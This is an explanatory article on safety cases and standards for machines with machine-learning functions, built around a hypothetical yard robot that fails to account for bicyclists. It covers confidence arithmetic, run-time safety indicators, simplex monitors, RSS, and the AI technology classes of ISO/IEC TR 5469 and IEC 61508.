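Prompts are another source of outside knowledge. According to Wagner and Carlan, UL 4600 gives engineers prompts of the form "Have you considered this?". A checklist of road users that other developers once forgot could remind the robot's developers of bicyclists even if no gatekeeper is available. Engineers can combine the two approaches, using the checklist to find what they may have missed and the safety argument to determine whether it matters for this robot.

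### Can anyone calculate how convincing an argument is?

Auditors would find it easier to decide if a safety case came with a number. Researchers have proposed several ways to assign a degree of confidence to each claim and combine them into an overall figure. The simplest way is to multiply them. If an argument needs five independent claims and an engineer is 95% confident in each, the overall confidence is

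0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If each claim is assigned 99%, the combined figure is about 95%. Hardly anyone can tell whether a hazard analysis should get 95% or 99%, but the choice could determine whether the robot is approved. The calculation also leaves out any claim the developers forgot to make.

The published techniques are more sophisticated, and many use Bayesian probability or other mathematical theories of belief. Burton and Herd point out that they still need reliable confidence values for the individual parts, but that these values are uncertain and partly a matter of judgement. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway investigated such techniques in 2017 and, according to Adler and Klaes, found "no plausible justification" for relying on one of them to decide which critical systems to deploy or keep in operation.

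Numbers are more useful for judging a single piece of evidence, such as a person detector's recall, which is the share of the people present that it detects. Herd and Burton warn against relying on a single measured value for such metrics in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*. In a blog post about their paper, Fraunhofer IKS describes a model with a measured recall of 98%. The conservative estimate is 96% after allowing for uncertainty in the measurement, and about 95% after also accounting for the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

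If a safety case required a recall of 97%, the model would meet the requirement with its measured recall but not with either conservative estimate. At 95% recall, the model misses 5 people in 100, two and a half times as many as the 2 it misses at 98%.

Herd and Burton use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same approach to software that detects traffic cones. In a test, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The opinion follows from these two counts:

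- belief: 2,334 ÷ (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.9558
- disbelief: 106 ÷ (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0434
- uncertainty: 2 ÷ (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0008

The three values add up to 1. The 2 added to each denominator represents the uncertainty that exists before any test. Its share shrinks as the number of tests grows, and with 2,440 cones it is almost zero. But this value depends only on the number of cones, not on whether they resemble the ones the vehicle will encounter. The paper therefore adds uncertainty for reasons such as insufficient knowledge about the quality of the data. The amount added depends on what someone knows about the data.

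The same limitation would affect the yard robot. Suppose that its detector achieves the same 95.66% in a test with 2,440 pedestrians, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.8% to 96.4%. Suppose also that bicyclists make up 5% of the people in the yard, and that the detector recognises only half of them. The recall in the yard is then

0.95 × 95.66% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 93.4%

This is below the interval. The statistics were correct for the people in the test, but the test included no bicyclists. Adding more pedestrians would narrow the interval and make the wrong figure look more certain.

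### Practical objections from the ExamAI discussions

Adler and Klaes reported several practical problems from their discussions of safety cases for certification. One is that auditors may disagree, and they have far more room to do so when judging whether an argument is convincing than when measuring the distance of a light curtain. A safety case framework from the British organisation Zenzic describes how to assess a case, but not under which conditions an auditor should accept it.

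Researchers do not agree on how to structure a safety case for machine learning either. A popular approach, AMLAS, splits the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, including that the training data are good enough and that the model is correct enough. Wolny and colleagues report that an auditor cannot settle one of these two claims without the other, because how good the data must be depends on how accurate the model has to be. They add that following the available guidance can hardly guarantee that a notified body will accept the result.

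Adler and Klaes suggest that a common set of high-level claims could make assessments more consistent. Under their proposal, developers first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that they have limited the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable. They then argue that they have reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. Auditors would know what to look for, but they could still disagree about what is practicable.

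Writing or auditing a safety case for a function that uses machine learning also requires knowledge of safety engineering and data science. Both fields lack skilled staff, and very few people have a strong background in both.

A supplier that doesn't want to reveal how its component works could show the manufacturer only the module's guarantees and demands. This would make counter-arguments harder to find, because different organisations know different things. The supplier of the robot's detector knows that its training pictures contain no bicyclists, while the customer knows that bicyclists use the yard. Neither would notice the problem unless the supplier shared that detail about the pictures.

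Checklists can be faster and cheaper than safety cases because they require less reasoning. Adler and Klaes reply that a safety case lets developers concentrate on what makes the product safer. The better choice probably depends on the machine. For a press with a light barrier, a safety case would mostly repeat what every safety engineer already knows. For the yard robot, a checklist is cheaper partly because it leaves out showing that the usual measures are enough.

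They also recommended trial areas where manufacturers could test the approach, and financial support for those who take part. These manufacturers would bear the cost of working out how to argue that such machines are safe, while their competitors could use the results.

### Checking assumptions after release

A safety case can also help once the machine is in operation. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement taken during operation to check whether a claim or assumption in the safety case still holds. Wagner and Carlan contrast SPIs, which are meant to detect when a claim might be false, with evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support the claim.

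The yard robot's developers could build one for the assumption about walking pace:

1. **Assumption:** nothing within 10 m of the robot moves faster than 1.6 m/s.
2. **Measurement:** the robot records the speed of everything that moves within 10 m. The developers count objects faster than 2 m/s, which leaves a margin for measurement errors.
3. **Threshold:** no more than 1 object in 10,000 may exceed that speed.
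4. **Response:** if more do, the robots in that yard go back to stopping for everything until engineers have investigated.

If the robots record 2,000 objects a day and 10 of them are bicyclists, the rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times the threshold. The developers would therefore know on the first day that the assumption was wrong.

The measurement must not depend on the assumption it is supposed to check. If the robot's software limits its speed estimates to the assumed 1.6 m/s, an SPI that uses those estimates will never show a bicyclist moving faster than that. The developers would have to calculate speeds from the raw sensor data or install a separate camera in the yard.

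An SPI is of little use if nobody has decided what happens when it crosses its threshold. Wagner and Carlan say that the response may include taking the whole fleet out of service while engineers look for the cause. Burton and Herd also mention restricting the operating conditions until the developers have a new argument that accounts for the discovery. Both responses cost the manufacturer money, so it may be tempted to set a lenient threshold.

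Monitoring could also become an excuse for releasing an unfinished product. Wagner and Carlan warn developers against setting low initial standards and relying on later updates to fix problems. In their framework, monitoring supplements careful engineering and testing before release.

Adler and Klaes see no reason why manufacturers could not use SPIs for many kinds of machinery, such as mobile machines in open yards. They also expect SPIs to help the authorities that monitor products on the market. That would require manufacturers to share the measurements.

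### Why waiting for accidents takes so long

Manufacturers already learn from accidents, but serious accidents are rare, so this takes a long time. Suppose that the developer of a self-driving car wants to show that its cars drive an average of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions happen at random, showing this with 95% confidence requires

3.85 million km × ln(20) ≈ 11.5 million km

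without a single collision. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day would need more than a year and a half. If one collision happens along the way, the required distance rises to about 18 million km. If the developer changes the software, some of the kilometres already driven may no longer count.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show a fatal crash rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. The paper criticises this and similar estimates because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

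Wagner and Carlan classify measurements of actual harm and near misses as lagging indicators. Leading indicators, such as how often sensors malfunction or the software fails to detect an object, can help predict harm. The table compares three indicators for a hypothetical yard robot that makes 50 evasive manoeuvres a day, of which 1 in 100 involves a bicyclist. The robot gets closer than 1 m to the bicyclist in 1 in 10 of those cases, and 1 in 100 of these close encounters ends in a collision.

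| What the developers count | What it tests | Average wait for one event |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres near an object faster than 2 m/s | The assumption about walking pace | 2 working days |
| Manoeuvres with less than 1 m of clearance | The claim that the robot keeps its distance | 20 working days |
| Collisions | The claim that the robot is acceptably safe | 2,000 working days, or about 8 years |

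With these invented numbers, counting collisions would take a thousand times as long as checking the assumption, and somebody might get hurt.

A large fleet can collect accident data much faster. Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.28 crashes per million miles where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 1.63 for its human benchmark. These figures are useful evidence about overall crash risk, but they would have given little warning that a power cut could overwhelm the remote staff in San Francisco, because that problem mainly caused delays and blocked roads. The number of cars per remote employee would have been a better indicator, since it would have shown the assumption weakening as the fleet grew.

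Burton argues that the goal should be a structured argument that the car follows safe driving principles in all foreseeable circumstances, rather than an arbitrary statistic. Collision rates can support such an argument, but they combine the effects of many assumptions in one figure, so the overall rate can be good even if one assumption fails badly in a rare situation.

### What about an assumption that nobody wrote down?

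If the developers never thought about bicyclists or about the speed of other people in the yard, they won't build an SPI for walking pace. More generally, they won't build an SPI for any assumption they haven't written down. This is a serious limitation, because the assumptions they wrote down are the ones they are most likely to have checked before release.

A higher-level claim can still reveal the problem. The claim that the robot always keeps at least 1 m away from people applies to everyone, however fast they move. If a bicyclist gets closer than that, the SPI for this claim registers a violation, even if the word "bicyclist" appears nowhere in the safety case. Adler and Klaes describe this as a way to find edge cases that the developers did not know about and therefore left out of the argument.

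The violation shows that something is wrong but not what. Engineers need recordings of the close encounters to notice that most involved bicyclists. They can then add the missing assumption to the safety case, attach an SPI to it and change the robot. Burton also recommends using simulation to reconstruct unexpected situations from the field and vary the conditions. This might show the engineers that the robot also misjudges people on scooters before anyone rides one across the yard.

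The robot has to endanger several people before this method makes the pattern clear. The SPI also works only if the robot can measure its distance from the person. If an infrared camera misses a worker in a thick winter jacket, the robot may pass within a few centimetres and record nothing unusual. The manufacturer would then depend on a separate camera in the yard, or on the worker reporting what happened.

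## Can safety functions be kept simple, or can the rules be extended to complex ones?

A safety case can show that a robot is safe only if nobody cycles through the yard, but cyclists may still enter. Manufacturers and standards committees can respond either by keeping safety functions simple enough for the existing standards or by extending the standards to functions that have to interpret a situation.

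### Making the old assumption true again

The owner of the yard could put up a fence with a turnstile too narrow for a bicycle. The robot's software would then not need to recognise bicyclists, and an auditor could check the protection by looking at the turnstile. This also fits the three-step method, in which removing a hazard comes before detecting it.

Other physical changes can remove other context assumptions. For example, if the owner moves the lorry bays away from the robot's route, nobody can step out from behind a parked lorry in front of the robot.

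Restricting access to an open yard may remove the reason for buying a robot that can share it with people. On a public street, a manufacturer has no right to put up a turnstile.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Manufacturers can also leave the surroundings unchanged and divide the machine's software in two. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

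Engineers then need strong evidence only for the monitor, the simple controller and the parts they rely on, such as the brakes. The complex controller can contain millions of learned parameters that nobody understands, as long as it cannot interfere with the monitor. The manufacturer can replace the complex controller with a newer version without verifying the monitor again.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes several versions of this idea. Its identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure over one that relies only on better AI. The simple controller may do nothing more than switch off the power.

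### A monitor for the yard robot

Suppose that the yard robot's planner uses machine learning to steer around people. A separate monitor repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It reads the distance to the nearest object from a laser scanner.
2. It reads the speed that the planner has requested.
3. It calculates how much distance the robot would need to stop from that speed, assuming that the object moves straight towards it.
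4. It passes on the planner's command if there is enough distance, and brakes if there is not.

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s², the robot takes 0.9 seconds to stop and travels 1 m. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.44 m in that time. With a margin of 0.2 m for measurement errors, the required distance is

1 + 1.44 + 0.2 = 2.64 m

The table repeats the calculation for lower speeds and for a bicyclist riding at 5 m/s.

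| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Distance required if others walk | Distance required if others may cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.64 m | 5.7 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.3 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.78 m | 1.8 m |

The robot can still steer around people, but it has to slow down first. To pass someone at a distance of 1 m, it can drive no faster than about 0.7 m/s. The monitor does not have to distinguish people from pallets or take the planner's choice of side as an input.

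Even this small calculation is easy to get wrong, because a robot in a sharp turn has only 1.5 m/s² left for braking. If it keeps turning while it brakes, it needs about 4 m at full speed instead of 2.64 m. The engineers must either use the larger distance or have the monitor limit how sharply the robot may turn at speed.

If the scanner detects everything, the brakes work and nothing moves faster than 1.6 m/s, the robot will not hit anyone while it is moving. Engineers can prove this with school mathematics and test it with a dummy on a rail. Existing rules cover such a function, since the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes speed and separation control. For many machines, this fully solves the problem that Adler and Klaes raised, because the safety function people depend on is simple again.

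### When the monitor has to know more

The monitor still relies on the assumption about walking pace. The engineers could replace 1.6 m/s with 5 m/s to allow for cyclists, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would then have to keep 3 m away from everyone. To pass a person at 1 m, it would have to slow to 0.14 m/s, or about half a kilometre an hour. A planner that can steer around people is of little use at that speed. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns of this effect, in which simple limits cancel out the benefit of a learned component by making it behave much like the limiter itself.

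A designer might therefore want the monitor to use 5 m/s only for bicyclists. It would then have to distinguish bicyclists from pedestrians, probably with a learned classifier. If it misclassifies a bicyclist as a pedestrian, it allows 2.64 m when 5.7 m is needed. The engineers would again have a situation-specific safety function.

Measuring speed instead of recognising bicycles avoids some of this. The monitor could assume at least walking pace for every object and a higher speed for anything that is already moving faster. It would also need an assumption about how quickly a slow bicyclist can speed up, but engineers can measure acceleration much more easily than they can define what a bicyclist looks like.

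Choosing among responses causes similar trouble. A monitor that can only brake may stop the robot just around a corner from an oncoming forklift, or on a railway crossing. If the designer adds a second response, such as driving on until the robot is off the crossing, the monitor has to select the safer one, and for that it needs information about what is coming and whether there is room ahead. A walking robot can fall when it stops, so even the basic response is complicated.

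Engineers can sometimes deal with this mathematically, using the barrier functions described in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. A barrier function defines a region of states in which the back-up controller can keep the machine safe under stated worst-case conditions. The yard robot's distance rule is a simple example, involving only a speed and a distance. For machines with more complicated movements, the region tends to exclude some safe states, so the monitor takes over more often than necessary.

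The monitor could also compare each picture with the learned software's training data and brake if the picture is too unusual. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in the training data, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A manufacturer may use a second learned model as the monitor, but must then justify that the two models are sufficiently independent. If both learned from pictures without bicyclists, they may well fail together.

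### Rules that state their assumptions about others

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, falls between simple and complex safety functions. What its rules require depends on the situation, but each rule is short enough to check by hand. The rule for following another car calculates a minimum distance from both cars' speeds and a few assumed limits.

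Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The car behind reacts after 0.5 seconds, may still accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² at most:

- distance during the reaction: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- braking distance of the car behind, from 21 m/s: 21² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 55 m
- braking distance of the car in front: 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m

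The car behind must keep about 40 m away. (The error that Koopman and colleagues found in this formula does not arise here, because the car in front brakes harder.) If the gap becomes too small, the rules prescribe a response, in this case braking. Other rules cover cars moving sideways, right of way and places with limited visibility.

The result holds only if the assumed limits do. If the car in front crashes into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the car behind needs about 65 m. An RSS developer would have to decide whether to allow for this. Cars that always did would leave gaps that other drivers would keep filling.

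IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must at least consider in a set of common driving scenarios, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It does not prescribe the values, so two developers can both follow the standard while one assumes braking at 6 m/s² and the other 9 m/s². But an auditor can see both numbers and ask for the reasons.

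This makes it much harder to overlook the hidden assumptions that make an implicit argument dangerous. If the yard robot's manufacturer had to list a maximum speed for every kind of road user, somebody would probably notice that bicyclists were missing. However, IEEE 2846 covers only road vehicles, so the manufacturer doesn't have to do this.

Neither RSS nor IEEE 2846 helps with a person the software has not detected. The rule for following another car requires that car's position and speed, and after the Cruise collision, the robotaxi's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. The rules can make the decision simple and easy to inspect, but they do not simplify the perception it depends on.

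### Estimating risk while the machine is running

Fixed limits have to suit the worst case, even when the worst case is very unlikely. SINADRA, an approach to situation-aware dynamic risk assessment that originated at Fraunhofer IESE, has the machine estimate the current risk instead. It uses Bayesian networks, which combine clues about the situation to estimate how likely others are to take different actions.

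An invented example shows the benefit. The yard robot approaches a parked lorry that might hide a bicyclist. At shift change, the chance of this is 1 in 50, and in the middle of the morning it is 1 in 5,000. If a bicyclist is there and the robot does not slow down, they collide in 1 case out of 10:

- shift change: 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500
- mid-morning: 1/5,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 50,000

If the manufacturer accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per lorry, the robot has to slow down at shift change but not in the morning, whereas a fixed rule would slow it down all day.

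The probabilities are now part of the safety function. If the employer moves the shift by an hour and nobody updates the robot, the robot will pass lorries at full speed when the risk is 20 times the accepted level. Run-time risk assessment replaces a few cautious assumptions with many more precise ones, and each can become outdated.

In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler calls SINADRA and monitoring the uncertainty of AI-based perception promising, but considers it unclear how to assure and certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. A cautious designer could let the estimate lower the robot's speed below the fixed monitor's limit, but never raise it above that limit. A wrong probability could then slow the robot unnecessarily or leave out some additional protection, but it could not weaken the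 monitor's own limit. The robot would gain less from the method, because it could not shorten the fixed distances.

### Technology classes and usage levels

A simple monitor cannot make some functions safe. A saw that must stop for a hand but not for a piece of wood needs recognition software, so its manufacturer needs rules for that software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the first step towards such rules. It notes that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI at the time, and that some explicitly prohibited it. As a technical report, it informs engineers but imposes no requirements. It covers protective functions, the second step of the three-step method, and offers no method for using AI in inherently safe design or user information.

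The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs:

- **Class I:** they can develop and review it with the existing standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a suitable set of additional methods.

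One product can contain components of different classes. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the program libraries that run a neural network are an example of Class I, because engineers can review them like other software. The trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple linear formula whose values an engineer chose by hand can be Class I, even if people call it AI.

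A second scale describes what the AI does. The examples for the yard robot are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A learned detector triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | Learned software reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the braking rule |
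| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner influences how often the monitor has to brake |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Learned software schedules battery charging on a separate computer |

Class I technology can follow the existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. According to the report, Class III technology has no known adequate solution at those levels. At level D, the class makes no difference. Software that continues to learn in operation is acceptable only at level D.

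The scale shows that the two responses are closely connected. Without a monitor, the yard robot's learned planner is at level A1, because people's safety depends on its decisions. With a simple monitor that can always stop the robot in time, the planner moves to level C. The manufacturer then has less to prove about the planner, but still has to prove something, because a planner that keeps driving towards people would require the monitor to stop the robot often.

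However, the classes sort software by technology, so they can miss the assumption that Adler and Klaes identified, which is about behaviour. If programmers write the rules for the evasive manoeuvre by hand, engineers can review the program with the existing standards, so it would raise no difficulty under this scheme, even though it would still steer into the path of a bicyclist nobody had thought of. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition names complex environments and vague specifications as relevant factors when engineers classify a use of AI, but a manufacturer that uses no AI has no reason to open the report.

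### The planned requirements for AI

ISO and the IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part will contain requirements and is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI as a development tool. The second part gives guidance, and the third will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the third part as a project whose voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026. None of the three parts has been published yet, so manufacturers can't cite them as standards.

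The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to the same classes. The IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026. The catalogue lists the new edition of the general part as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026, so the 2010 edition remains in force.

The IEC's summary of the final text confirms that the new edition defines software technology classes I, II and III. The IEC describes the general part's treatment of AI as a clarification of the scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. Manufacturers are therefore unlikely to find a new set of tables for machine learning in IEC 61508 itself.

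The summaries leave open exactly how the standard will treat each class, and the 2025 drafts were inconsistent. The IEC's draft of the general part applied the standard to Class I, and to Class II in combination with TS 22440. It mentioned Class III only in a note allowing integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. The draft of the software part mentioned Classes II and III together in a sentence fragment with no verb, so readers could not tell whether the standard applied to them. This matters to the maker of a saw with a trained hand detector, who needs to know whether an assessor can accept the detector at all.

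If the final text of the new IEC 61508 keeps the link to TS 22440, the two documents will depend on each other. A manufacturer with Class II software could not fully apply the new standard until TS 22440 is available.

### How effective do the techniques have to be?

Adler and Klaes raised two objections to extending the rules in this way. One is that no standard specifies how effective the existing techniques for conventional software have to be. They imagined a committee adding tables for machine learning to IEC 61508, with columns for the integrity levels and rows for techniques such as checking the training data. At each integrity level, the new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones, but the committee would have nothing to compare them with.

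According to the IEC's 2025 draft, the existing requirements are based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. This is a reasonable basis for techniques that engineers have used for decades. Engineers have much less experience with learned safety functions, so a committee writing the tables now would mostly be recording expert opinion.

Engineers can read a conventional program and follow its logic, but they cannot do this with a large neural network. This difference justifies demanding proof of how effective the techniques are for machine learning, even though committees accepted conventional software without such proof. Engineers can measure how often a network is wrong, but the error rates compare poorly with the targets for the integrity levels.

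The second objection is that learned classifiers make too many errors. Adler and Klaes compared their error rates, 1 in 1,000 at best, with SIL 4, which allows at most 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. Even the best classifiers would have to cut their error rate at least tenfold.

Two more recent measurements are no better than that. The detector in the subjective logic paper missed about 4% of traffic cones, and the one in the Fraunhofer IKS example missed about 2% of people. Both were examples for demonstrating a statistical method, so they do not establish the lowest error rate that developers can achieve today, but they suggest that rates of a few per cent still occur.

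### Errors per picture and failures per demand

The comparison has a weakness, because a misclassified picture is not the same as a failed safety function. Suppose that the yard robot takes ten pictures of a person before it has to brake, and that it brakes if it recognises the person in any of them. Its software misses a person in 1 picture out of 100. The chance of missing the same person in all ten pictures depends on why the software makes mistakes:

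| How the misses occur | Missed pictures | Missed people |
|---|---|---|
| At random, independently in each picture | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Half at random, half because the software never recognises certain people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Only because the software never recognises certain people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The error rate per picture is the same in every row, but the failure rate per demand ranges from practically zero to 1 in 100. The first row is unrealistic, because consecutive pictures show the same person in the same clothes and light. In the other two rows, nearly all the danger comes from people whom the software consistently misses. An average error rate does not indicate how many such people there are.

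Braking for a single picture also causes unnecessary stops. At ten pictures a second, the robot takes 288,000 pictures in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly detects a person in 1 picture out of 10,000, it makes about 29 such stops per shift. The developers could require three pictures in a row to show a person before the robot brakes, but it would then brake 0.2 seconds later and travel another 0.4 m at full speed.

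The choice of scale matters as well. A miss rate of 1 in 200 people falls within the SIL 2 band for failures per demand. But the yard robot might meet five people an hour, so the hourly bands are the relevant ones:

5 per hour × 1/200 = 0.025 per hour

This is 2,500 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Adler and Klaes quoted the target per demand, which made the gap look smaller than it is for a machine that meets people all day. But most people the robot fails to detect won't get hurt, because they will step aside or are not in its path.

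As with the saw, the comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the targets are for random hardware faults. It does show that developers would have to measure how many people the whole system misses throughout an encounter.

Such a measurement takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, the developers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. To show a miss rate below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, with five encounters an hour, they need about 1.5 million, which would take one robot with 50 encounters a day 30,000 working days. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that such statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to what the machine meets in operation. It suggests including more of the rare but dangerous events than would occur naturally.

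A second sensor of a different kind can reduce the burden. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 person in 200 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same person once in 40,000 encounters. Dark clothing might hide someone from the camera without affecting the scanner much, but a parked lorry would hide them from both. The developers have to argue that such common causes are rare, and they can't do that by following a table of techniques.

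### Which response suits which machine?

The choice depends mainly on whether engineers can derive the right response from something they can measure.

| Machine | Sufficient response | What a safety case should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Press with a light curtain | The existing standards | Little that the standards do not already cover |
| Arm that slows down for people, or truck in a closed hall | A simple monitor based on distance | What the arm carries, and who can enter the hall |
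| Robot in an open yard | Physical restrictions and a simple monitor over the planner | How fast others move, where they may be hidden, and where stopping is dangerous |
| Saw that recognises hands | A conventional guard for now, and extended rules once they exist | Which hands the software misses during a whole approach |
| Robotaxi | None of these responses alone | The complete argument, including perception and the behaviour of the fleet |

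A safety case can combine these pieces. The yard robot's manufacturer could use the proof of the monitor as evidence that the robot stops in time, and attach a safety performance indicator to the proof's assumption about speed. If a bicyclist appears, the proof is still correct, but the safety case shows that it no longer applies.

The extended rules also allow this. In 2022, Adler and Klaes thought the draft of TR 5469 was moving towards a rule-based approach. The published report contains the classification table, but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition also makes the criteria for accepting each technique part of an overall argument, and it suggests presenting that argument as an assurance case. A manufacturer could use the table to find out what evidence it needs and the safety case to explain why that evidence is enough for its own machine.

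For the saw, the rules for learned software matter most, because no simpler measurement reliably distinguishes a gloved hand from a board. Until those rules exist, the camera can only supplement a conventional guard.

The robotaxi is the hardest case. A simple distance rule can keep it from hitting the car ahead, and an equally simple rule to stay still after any possible contact with a person could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But a stopped car may also be blocking an ambulance, and a person or system has to understand the scene to decide whether the car should move.
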